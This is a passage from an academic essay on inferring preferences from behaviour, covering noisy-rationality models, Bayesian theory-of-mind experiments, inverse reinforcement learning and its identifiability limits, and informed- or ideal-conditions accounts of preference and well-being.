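where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718... raised to the power *x*, and the sum runs over every available option *b*. The probability of an option is thus proportional to exp(β × expected utility), and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably the agent takes the better option. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, whatever it wants. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always taking the best option. Other names for the same model are Boltzmann rationality, softmax choice and the Luce–Shepard choice rule.

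With two boxes, only the difference in expected utility matters:

P(red) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (EU(red) − EU(blue)))).

Ann's boxes differ by 6, so she takes the red one 99.8 per cent of the time if β = 1 and 77 per cent if β = 0.2. Carla and Dev, whose boxes are tied, take the red box half the time at any value of β.

Suppose an observer doesn't know β. The agent takes the better box 73 per cent of the time if the boxes differ in utility by 1 and β = 1, but also if they differ by 0.1 and β = 10. The observer can therefore infer only the product of β and the difference in utility from how often the agent takes the better box. A person who takes the apple 73 per cent of the time may like apples much better than the alternative and choose carelessly, or like them slightly better and choose carefully. The observer can't conclude from the frequencies alone that she likes apples less than someone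 who takes them 90 per cent of the time.

Comparisons within one person are safer, as long as her β stays the same. If she chooses apples over oranges 73 per cent of the time and oranges over pears 88 per cent of the time, β times the difference in utility is about 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the second difference is about twice the first. An observer could also express the differences in money. If adding £1 to the orange makes her choose each fruit half the time, the apple is worth about £1 more to her than the orange.

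The "noise" may come from gaps in the observer's knowledge rather than from the chooser's mistakes. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always take the option they value most, but care about some features that the observer cannot see. If the values of these hidden features follow a bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the observed choices will match the formula. On this reading, the woman who takes an orange 27 per cent of the time may do so because she has noticed that the apple is bruised. The frequencies alone do not show which explanation is correct. Economists have used such models for decades to study which cars, telephone services and refrigerators people choose.

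### From choices back to preferences

The formula gives the probability of a choice given the agent's preferences, so an observer can use Bayes' rule to infer the preferences from the choice. The observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis about what the agent wants, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

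Suppose the lids are open and β = 1. The observer thinks a woman is equally likely to prefer the apple or the orange, in either case by one unit of utility. The woman takes the apple. Someone who preferred the apple would take it 73 per cent of the time, and someone who preferred the orange would take the apple 27 per cent of the time, so the observer's probability that she prefers the apple rises from 50 to 73 per cent. Four apples in a row would raise it to 98 per cent, but three apples and an orange would raise it to only 88 per cent.

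With the lids shut, the formula gives Ann and Ben the same probability of every choice, so the observer cannot use it to tell them apart. The observer also needs a model of what the agent believes. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a fuller version of the method, which multiplies three probabilities: the probability of the action given the agent's beliefs and desires, the probability of those beliefs given what the agent could see, and the probability the observer gave beforehand to the agent's desires and initial beliefs.

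This is close to a numerical form of charity. The probability of the action is a less strict version of the Rationalization Principle, and the probability of the beliefs depends on the assumption that the agent learns sensibly from evidence. An observer can apply Lewis's principle of humanity through the starting probabilities, for example by assigning a very low probability to a basic craving for a saucer of mud. But Bayes' rule does not determine what the starting probabilities should be.

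Computer scientists call a version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, the machine observes somebody's behaviour and tries to infer their reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann 2017) traces how the methods developed. The early algorithms of Andrew Ng, Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume noisy rationality. Inferring a reward function is more ambitious than imitation, but often more useful. A machine that copies a driver can at best drive as well as she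 does on roads like hers, whereas one that pursues her goals may drive better and cope with unfamiliar roads.

Most of these methods assume that the person being watched already knows how to get what she wants, which is often false of someone in a new job or city. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, instead consider an agent that starts badly and improves. They model the agent as either becoming noisily rational over time or having "no regret", meaning roughly that its average shortfall from the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero. They prove that an algorithm will learn the agent's preferences to a guaranteed standard in some of these cases, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

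### How people interpret one another

People seem to make similar inferences without any mathematics. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, imagine Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed that the library was open. But he might have needed the book so badly that he tried even though he was almost sure the library was closed. The second explanation is more plausible if he goes at midnight on a Saturday, when hardly anyone would expect a library to be open.

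To measure such judgements, the 2017 study showed participants a cartoon student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks may visit his campus, which has only two parking spots. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appeared on the screen.

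Sixteen participants watched scenarios like this one. They rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck, and also rated what he had believed was in the far spot before he set out. In the full model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, loses a little utility with each step and chooses with some noise. The researchers correlated the inferences of this model and three simpler ones with the average human judgements in 73 scenarios. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

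| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student already knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Simple cues from the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the inferences about desires worse, as we should expect if people infer beliefs and desires together. In a second experiment, participants knew which food the agent liked and had to infer from its path where three hidden food carts were. The full model's correlation with their answers was again 0.91.

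These figures slightly overstate the model's success. The simple movement cues predicted belief judgements about as well as the full model did, though only after the researchers had fitted ten weights to the data. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as those in which the student checks the far spot and turns back. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions about desires in individual scenarios barely correlated with people's judgements (0.07). The researchers also left out five further scenarios in which the student took a route that no combination of beliefs and desires could justify. In the 2011 study, scenarios of this kind had produced most of the model's largest errors. The model is therefore much better at describing how people interpret sensible behaviour than senseless behaviour.

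Such experiments also cannot show that people's inferences are correct, because a cartoon student has no real taste in food. Even β came from the participants' judgements, so it measures how reliable they thought the student was.

Young children consider what else an agent could have chosen. In an experiment by Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman, which Lucas and colleagues reanalyse, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box. The box held 100, 50 or 18 per cent red discs, and the rest were blue flowers. The children then picked the toy they thought Squirrel liked. Over two rounds with different toys, they picked the kind he had taken an average of 0.96, 1.29 and 1.67 times, respectively. They were right to draw the strongest conclusion from the last box, because someone grabbing five toys at random would get all red discs about 3 per cent of the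 time from the 50 per cent box, but only about once in 5,000 attempts from the 18 per cent box.

Children also consider what the agent knows. In experiments reported in *Beliefs about desires* by Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues, two puppets each chose a rambutan, a fruit only one of them had tasted before. When children aged four and five heard that one puppet had said "Yum!" and the other "Yuck!", all 16 thought the puppet who knew the fruit had said "Yum!". In another group, 15 of 16 thought the inexperienced puppet was the one who had changed its mind after a bite. In the reverse task, children were told only that one puppet had changed its mind, and 13 of 16 picked that puppet as the one who hadn't known the taste. The groups were small, but the results are lopsided enough to suggest that children don't treat every choice as equally good evidence of what someone likes.

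*An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation* (Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues, 2024) tests charity more directly. If people are charitable, they should by default expect others to draw the same conclusions from the same evidence as they would. The researchers gave 232 participants short dialogues containing endorsements of a made-up medical product and dubious arguments such as slippery slopes. About half the participants rated how convinced they were, from 0 to 100, and the rest rated how convinced a character in the dialogue should be. The two groups' ratings averaged 46 and 47 for the arguments, and 49 and 48 for the endorsements.

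In a second study, 100 British participants rated the expertise and trustworthiness of the politicians Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, and guessed how a staunch supporter of each would rate him. They then judged a policy that the politician had endorsed, both from their own point of view and from the supporter's. A Bayesian formula used the ratings of expertise and trustworthiness to predict these policy judgments.

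| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak's policy, own view | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Sunak's policy, supporter's view | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Starmer's policy, own view | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Starmer's policy, supporter's view | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The formula's predictions were too low every time but followed the right pattern. Participants apparently thought that supporters started from different opinions but reasoned in much the same way. The first study is less convincing because of the word "should". A participant may think that the character ought to be exactly as convinced as she is, and still expect him to be more gullible. Both studies concern beliefs, so they support only the part of charity about how people learn from evidence.

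### False beliefs and temptation

Random noise is a bad description of many human failings, because people often err in the same direction. Suppose a man smokes every day and wishes he didn't. An observer who treats each cigarette as an independent slip will soon find so many slips implausible and conclude that he would rather smoke. If she starts with even odds and the product of β and the difference in utility is 1, then after ten cigarettes the odds that he prefers smoking are about 22,000 to 1, and they rise with each further cigarette she observes.

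Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to solve this problem by building particular failings into the model. Their agents choose noisily and can also have false beliefs and be impatient. An impatient agent counts a reward *d* steps away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures the impatience. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, and it can make people abandon their own plans.

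Suppose *k* = 1 and Alice would get 10 units of utility from a vegetarian café five steps away, and 6 from a doughnut shop that she will pass after three steps. At the start, the café is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7 to her and the doughnuts 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in. Alice is naive, because she expected to keep her original ranking. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

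A model with only noise explains neither route well. An identical doughnut shop stood slightly closer to Alice's starting point, so if she had simply wanted doughnuts she would have gone there. Beth's detour looks like a waste of time. The richer model computes how well many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise explain each route. From Alice's route it infers either that she chooses very erratically or that she is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to have resisted the doughnuts. If a noodle shop on Beth's route turns out to be closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

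Allowing for impatience can reverse the conclusion about what someone prefers. In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A model without impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. The model with impatience gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human subjects also thought the agent preferred the café. Both figures are close to an even split, and the second had a margin of error of 7 points either way. Still, these subjects were clearly not just counting visits. When other subjects wrote their own explanations of a single route, without knowing what the agent knew, they cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also favoured those explanations.

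### Separating what an agent wants from how it errs

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which failings their agents could have. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot learn both an agent's preferences and its failings from its behaviour without further assumptions.

They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which contains all of its skill, biases and mistakes. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the agent's actual policy. The proof assumes that the observer already knows all of π, so watching for longer would not help.

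For any policy and any reward function at all, some planner fits. To see why, imagine a man who takes the apple whenever he has a choice between an apple and an orange. All of the following explanations predict exactly what he does:

| Explanation | What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Apples | Competently |
| Indifferent | Nothing | He takes the apple whatever he wants |
| Greedy | To do whatever he in fact does | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
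| Anti-greedy | To avoid whatever he in fact does | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | To avoid apples | As competently as in the ordinary explanation, but against his own wishes |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. The greedy one makes every human being perfectly rational, because it assumes that people most prefer whatever they do. The anti-greedy one has a counterpart in the noisy-rationality formula. Choice frequencies fix only the product of β and the difference in utility, which stays the same if both change sign. An agent with β = −1 who prefers the orange by one unit will take the apple 73 per cent of the time, and so will an agent with β = 1 who prefers the apple by one unit. Modellers exclude the first case by assuming that β is positive, a charitable assumption that they have not confirmed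 by observation.

Preferring simpler explanations does not exclude the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Running the planner on the reward function in any fitting explanation produces the policy, so no fitting explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. A programmer can write each degenerate explanation by adding a line or two of code to the policy, so these explanations are about as short as possible. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the ordinary one, so it is practically as simple.

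A realistic account of a person is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe exactly how she errs. In one experiment, the amounts people offered for goods depended on the last digits of their social security number, which they had just thought about, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details, and writing it would also require taking sides where people disagree about what is rational.

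This last claim is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity depend on a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation was the shortest. That seems a minor weakness. The reversed explanation alone defeats the appeal to simplicity, because an observer who cannot tell whether a man loves apples or hates them has learned nothing useful about his tastes. A machine built to serve him could do great harm, because whatever it did, some reward function that fits his behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

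The problem resembles that of Eve, whose bizarre beliefs made her choices match Ann's, but here the observer can know everything the agent believes and still infer the wrong preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake.

### What stronger assumptions make it possible to infer

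Two recent studies work out how much an observer can infer from particular assumptions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer can measure what the agent is trying to maximise. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer has watched it. From these assumptions, they derive which actions the observer can rule out in a new setting.

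Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two-fifths of its patients naturally have a certain blood pressure. Among these patients, A always works and B works half the time. The hospital now wants to use the system for people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at this level. The system's past behaviour doesn't show what it believes the drug would do to the other three-fifths of patients. If it believes that A would fail for all of them and B would work for all of them, it expects A to succeed for 40 per cent of patients and B for 80 per cent. If it believes the opposite, it expects A to succeed for everyone and B for 20 per cent, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

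The answer would be different if nine-tenths of the original patients had had this level of blood pressure. With the same success rates among them, the system would expect A to work for at least 90 per cent of people and B for at most 55 per cent, so it would not choose B. An observer can thus make firm predictions about new settings that are similar enough to old ones. Watching a competent agent in several settings narrows the range further. But if the agent learns only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, the observer can rule out nothing. She can also rule out nothing if she has no idea how the agent's real goal relates to the one she measures, so these bounds do not solve the problem of finding out what an agent wants.

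Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, aim to recover the preferences of an agent that may misread its menu. For example, someone who asks an AI agent for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation may get a paper from a political science journal, because the agent understands "economics" too broadly. In their model, the agent converts each menu into an interpreted menu, which may omit some options and add others, and recommends its favourite from that. The observer sees only the original menu and the recommendation. If the agent could misread menus in any way, its recommendations would reveal nothing about its preferences. Kops and Tsakas therefore assume that when one menu contains another, the interpreted version of the larger menu contains the interpreted version of the smaller one.

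This modest assumption is enough to reveal some preferences. Suppose the agent recommends paper Y when asked about economics and paper X when asked about all the social sciences. It must have been considering Y the first time, so by the assumption it was also considering Y the second time, and therefore it prefers X to Y. But the assumption doesn't settle every comparison. In one example with three options, the recommendations establish only that the agent prefers the first to the second, and the third could rank anywhere.

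Under the stronger assumption that the agent never treats one menu as part of another unless it really is, the observer can recover both the preferences and the misreading completely. For example, an agent might prefer apples to oranges and oranges to pears, but read "apple" as orange, "orange" as pear and "pear" as apple. Offered an apple or an orange, it considers an orange and a pear and recommends the orange. An observer who assumed it read the menu correctly would conclude that it prefers oranges to apples. Yet when all three fruits are on offer, it recommends the apple, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Menus with only one item reveal how the agent reads each word, since it recommends an orange when offered only an apple. The observer can then recover its real ranking.

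The agent's preferences are consistent here, even though its choices look irrational. The theorem applies only to an agent that gives one definite recommendation for every menu and never ranks two options equally, so it doesn't cover an agent that answers the same question differently on different days.

### Where observers' assumptions come from

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it, even though the impossibility proof applies to people as well as machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. For example, when we see a man take an apple, we don't seriously consider that he hates apples and reliably chooses what he hates.

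A commenter called Veedrac objected that the proof shows only that simplicity can't separate two abstract pairs of planner and reward. Simplicity might still separate two physical people, one who competently pursues good outcomes and one who pursues bad outcomes and reliably gets the opposite. Stuart Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019) that there is no fact about which preferences an agent has. To attribute preferences to an agent is to take a stance towards it, much as Dennett's interpreter does to predict behaviour. Humans take similar stances towards one another because they evolved similar "empathy" machinery, which models other people's goals and reasoning on their own. An AI without this machinery could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are fully rational.

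Armstrong is right that observers bring substantive assumptions, and Lewis's principle of humanity is one. But Armstrong's claim that there is no fact of the matter doesn't follow from the proof, which concerns only what an observer can infer from a policy. If preferences are among the causes of behaviour, as mentalists hold, a man who wants apples and a man who hates them but always acts against his wishes would presumably have different brains, even if they behaved identically. Veedrac could appeal to that difference. To use evidence about brains, however, an observer would need a theory of which physical states amount to wanting something, and behaviour alone cannot provide one.

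Observers must also decide which of a person's conflicting evaluations to count as her preference. Evans and colleagues use the value Alice would give each meal if she ignored delay, so they count her visit to the doughnut shop as a failure to get what she prefers. Another modeller could say that she preferred the café when she set out and the doughnuts when she reached the shop, and that she made no mistake at either point.

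## The ideal-conditions view of preference

One way to decide whether Alice prefers the café or the doughnuts is to ask what she would choose if nothing interfered. The ideal-conditions view generalizes this idea. It holds that an agent prefers *x* to *y* if and only if it would choose *x* over *y* in conditions C, where C is a list of conditions that exclude ignorance and error. A charitable interpreter tries to explain the choices an agent has made. On the ideal-conditions view, an agent's preferences depend on the choices it would make in better circumstances, and it may never get the chance to make most of those choices.

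"Would choose" has to mean "would reliably choose", so that mere picking doesn't count as a preference.

### What the conditions contain

The ideal conditions, C, usually require that the agent knows the relevant facts, understands the options, reasons carefully, and acts without a slip or outside pressure. Suppose the apple is in the red box and the orange is in the blue one, and four people all took the red box when the lids were shut. Opening the lids is enough to distinguish them. Ann still takes red. Ben, who thought the orange was in the red box, switches to blue. Dev, who had been picking at random, now reliably takes red, and Carla still takes either.

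Ignorance is only one obstacle. Each of the following people took the red box, and so got the apple, although they wanted the orange:

| Missing condition | Why the person took the red box |
|---|---|
| Relevant facts known | He thought the orange was in it |
| Options understood | She thought she was choosing which box to give away |
| Careful reasoning | She read a notice saying that the labels were the wrong way round, but didn't work out what followed |
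| No slip | He reached for the blue box and caught the red one |
| No pressure | Her host was holding out the red box, and refusing it seemed rude |

If we supply the missing condition, each of them takes the blue box. The last row is the most debatable because the guest may really prefer an apple and a happy host to an orange and an offended one, in which case nothing distorted her choice.

Supplying only some of the ideal conditions can make choices a worse guide to preferences. The woman who thinks she is choosing which box to give away gets the orange about half the time when the lids are shut and she doesn't know where the fruits are. When the lids are open, she always names the apple's box as the one to give away, so she always ends up with the apple.

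### Three different claims

People who appeal to ideal conditions (C) may be making any of three claims. The evidential claim is that choices in C are the best evidence of what an agent prefers. The constitutive claim is that preferring *x* to *y* consists in being disposed to choose *x* over *y* in C. The welfare claim is that what an agent would choose in C determines what is good for it.

Mentalists can accept the evidential claim, since a state of mind may be easiest to detect when nothing interferes. The constitutive claim is closer to behaviourism. It treats a preference as something like the solubility of a sugar lump, which is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Vredenburgh, in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, defends an account of this general kind, on which preferences are dispositions to choose. Different psychological mechanisms can produce the same disposition,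 and she argues that the disposition sometimes explains a choice better than the mechanism does.

The two claims explain differently why these conditions matter. We prefer to read a watch in good light because the time doesn't depend on our reading, and good light helps us get it right. The evidential claim justifies C in the same way. But *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of theories of well-being, points out that philosophers who idealise an agent's responses usually think those responses *constitute* the fact in question rather than merely track it. They therefore need another reason to trust an informed choice over a drunken one. They might say that people disown choices they made in ignorance. After eating the wasabi, Sam would say "I didn't want that". However, this sounds like a report of what Sam wanted at the time, which supports the evidential claim.

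### Informed preferences and a person's good

Most of the literature concerns the welfare claim. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, imagines Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly believes that medicine B is, so his *actual* preference is for B. His *informed* preference is for A, because he would prefer A if he knew the medical facts and made full use of them. In earlier work, Harsanyi called such preferences "true preferences" and also required the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He argued that welfare economics and ethics should be concerned with these preferences rather than mistaken ones.

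Harsanyi did not deny that Ron prefers B, since a mistaken preference is still a preference. He described informed preferences as theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. He was deciding which preferences should count, not defining preference. He came closer to a definition when he discussed "spurious" preferences. On his account, neurotics who constantly wash their hands have no real preference for doing so, and people who have convinced themselves that they like whatever is fashionable have no real preference for it.

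Harsanyi also wanted each person's own judgement to be decisive. If a drug addict concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, and seeks treatment, his informed preference is to quit, even if he keeps taking it. If he concludes the opposite after equally careful thought, we have to accept that too. Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred being able to think clearly, and on Harsanyi's view nobody else could overrule him.

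The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test in 1979. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Suppose a woman dislikes a colleague only because his accent reminds her of a bad teacher. If the dislike would fade once she had thought about this often enough, it is irrational by Brandt's test.

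Peter Railton moved from what an informed person would want for herself to what she would want for her uninformed self. According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011), Railton holds that something is good for a person exactly when a fully informed version of her, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want it. This change helps in Dev's case, because a fully informed Dev would already know where the apple is and would not want to look under the lids himself. But he would want the real Dev to look, and looking would clearly be good for the real Dev.

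Even so, satisfying an informed preference does not always benefit the person who has it. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo points out that someone can prefer to suffer a harm in another person's place without being irrational. He adds that a person might feel indifferent or even upset on getting what her perfectly rational self prefers. Fanciullo distinguishes "genuine" preferences, which depend only on what attracts or repels a person, from "behavioural" preferences, which reflect everything that moves her to act. In an example he takes from Daniel Hausman, Jill would enjoy wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. She genuinely prefers wine and behaviourally prefers water. More information would not remove this ambiguity, because Jill already knows everything relevant to her choice.

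*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues, more radically, that Harsanyi's own reasons for replacing actual preferences with informed ones lead to the conclusion that happiness is what ultimately matters. Harsanyi had resisted this conclusion, arguing that people want real success and real affection, not just the pleasant belief that they have them. An observer who only wants to know what Jill prefers need not settle this dispute.

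### How economists set mistakes aside

Economists needed a practical version of the idea because people's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it. Their median valuation was $7.12. Both groups faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money.

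Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would have chosen without such influences, which Hausman calls "preference purification". Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. These conditions are one way to specify C.

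Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a way to correct for false beliefs. They infer people's beliefs from bets, assuming that everybody prefers more money to less, and then calculate what those people would have chosen if their beliefs had been correct. An observer could test beliefs about the boxes by offering £1 for correctly naming the one with the apple. Ann would name red and Ben would name blue. The observer could then tell, without opening the boxes, that Ann wanted the apple and Ben the orange.

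Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid hidden preferences. They describe every choice by the available options and its "ancillary conditions", such as when the person decides or how the options are presented. These conditions can affect what a person chooses, but the economist treats them as irrelevant to how good the options are. A person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if, roughly, she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Before applying this test, the economist may discard some choices, such as those made when the person was confused or manipulated.

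Suppose a man takes fruit instead of cake at breakfast and at lunch, but takes cake when a fire alarm is ringing and he grabs the nearest plate. If we discard the choice he made during the alarm, he unambiguously chooses fruit. But if he instead takes whichever is at the front of the counter, it isn't obvious which choices to discard, and Bernheim and Rangel would rather accept the ambiguity than overrule some of them without a good reason. They would say the same about Alice, whose pattern of choices doesn't settle which one to trust. Some people would trust the choice she made from a distance, because temptation had not yet affected it, while others would trust the one she made at the door, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near.

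### The argument from error

The case for the ideal-conditions view starts from the fact that people make mistakes. It runs as follows:

1. People sometimes choose *y* although they prefer *x*.
2. Whenever this happens, something has gone wrong. They lacked a fact, misunderstood the options, reasoned badly, slipped, or acted under pressure.
3. If nothing had gone wrong, and everything else had stayed the same, they would have chosen *x*.
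4. In conditions C, nothing of this kind goes wrong.
5. So people who prefer *x* to *y* would choose *x* in C.

Sam's spoonful of wasabi illustrates the first premise, but calling the spoonful a mistake assumes that Sam already preferred avocado, whatever C turns out to be. The argument therefore supports the evidential claim better than the constitutive one. Preferences and choices in C might be different things even if they always agreed.

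The argument also shows only that someone who prefers *x* would reliably choose it in C. For the full "if and only if", we need to add that nobody would reliably choose *x* in C without preferring it. A man who always takes the left-hand box out of habit is a counterexample unless C also requires him to pay attention. Someone who knows all the facts and still lights a cigarette he wishes he didn't want casts doubt on the second premise, which is why Sunstein and Thaler include self-control among their conditions. The welfare claim further requires that it is always good for people to get what they prefer, and the person who takes on another's harm is a counterexample to that.

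Most of the serious objections concern the argument's list of things that can go wrong and its assumption that we could correct them without changing anything else.

### Whether anyone can specify the conditions

It may be impossible to define C except as the conditions in which people choose what they prefer. The view would then be true but useless, since an observer would need to know the preference before she could tell whether the conditions were right.

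In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. Perhaps hunger distorted their judgement, or perhaps the workers who had just had lunch failed to imagine how much they would want a Mars bar. We cannot say which group was in better conditions unless we already have a view about which snack they prefer. Similarly, the mug experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

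Some conditions do have independent tests. Energy companies often sell the same product on different tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues agree that we can reasonably call this a mistake, since we can safely assume that customers prefer to pay less for the same energy. An observer can also find out whether someone knew where the apple was without knowing whether she likes apples. The objection is therefore weak against conditions about facts, understanding and slips, but much stronger against any attempt to say which mood or distribution of attention is ideal.

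### When information changes the preference

Information can change what someone wants, so an informed choice may show a new preference rather than the original one. Suppose two friends prefer figs to apples until they learn that wasps sometimes die inside figs. Both switch to apples. One has always refused to eat animals and had not realised that figs could contain them. The other has no such principle but is disgusted. In terms of expected utility, the first friend's probabilities have changed but her utilities have not, whereas the second friend's utilities have changed. We can reasonably say that the first friend never wanted to eat figs with wasps in them, but it would be odd to say that the second secretly preferred apples while she was enjoying figs.

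A defender of the view can answer that C should include only information that affects choices by correcting beliefs. Someone who sees only the switch to apples cannot tell which kind of change occurred, but other choices may help. When the first friend learns that cochineal, a red food colouring, comes from insects, she will give up sweets that contain it, while the second may go on eating them. The answer therefore works, but it depends on a pattern of choices rather than a single choice in C. Brandt needs this answer less, because he was evaluating desires rather than reporting them. If thinking about the bad teacher changes how a woman feels about her colleague, his test has done what it was meant to do.

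Choosing an option can change a person's preferences. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. Knowing this does not help her choose. Harsanyi would rely only on her present informed preferences. This gives an answer if she now prefers one of the two options, but she may not.

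### The order of learning

People may also end up with different preferences depending on the order in which they learn or think about things. The statistician Leonard Savage described how he changed his mind about four gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
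| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But expected utility theory does not allow this combination, because

EU(1) − EU(2) = EU(3) − EU(4) = 0.11 × *u*($500,000) − 0.10 × *u*($2,500,000) − 0.01 × *u*(nothing).

Savage imagined settling the gambles by drawing one of 100 lottery tickets. With 89 of the tickets, it made no difference which gamble in a pair he had chosen. With the other 11, both pairs offered the same choice: a certain $500,000, or ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should therefore prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Savage found that he preferred the certain $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

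Infante and colleagues reply that the lottery tickets only gave Savage another inclination, which he happened to trust more than the others. Someone who trusted her preference for Gamble 4 could have kept it and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. She would have known as much as Savage and been just as consistent.

The best response is to count an agent as preferring *x* to *y* only if it would choose *x* whatever order it learned and reflected in. If different orders lead to different choices, the agent has no settled preference between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such gaps in an agent's preferences "multiply resolvable", as opposed to gaps that we can fill in only one way. The amended view attributes fewer preferences to agents, but none of them depends on the order of learning and reflection.

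### Whether the informed agent is the same agent

Taken literally, full information would include what every available life is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that accounts based on it are unworkable, partly because some lives are hard to sample. Someone who remembers several years in a city cannot find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who knows no other way of life. If she forgot the city first, she would have to compare the two lives later, from a third point of view that might not represent either accurately.

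Connie Rosati added in 1995 that learning so much would change a person's character, and that it is unclear why the resulting person's preferences should have any authority over the original person. Relying on those preferences conflicts with one of the main attractions of basing a person's good on her own desires. As *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* puts it, the standards by which we judge her life should not be completely alien to her own ends.

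Railton's version helps a little, because the informed self acts as an adviser and doesn't have to share the agent's tastes. But Shemmer argues that the adviser could not reasonably want the agent to want something it would be irrational for her to want. The information the adviser could reliably convey to her therefore limits what it can recommend. Railton's version is also not much use as a definition of preference, because it is no longer about what the agent would *choose* between *x* and *y*.

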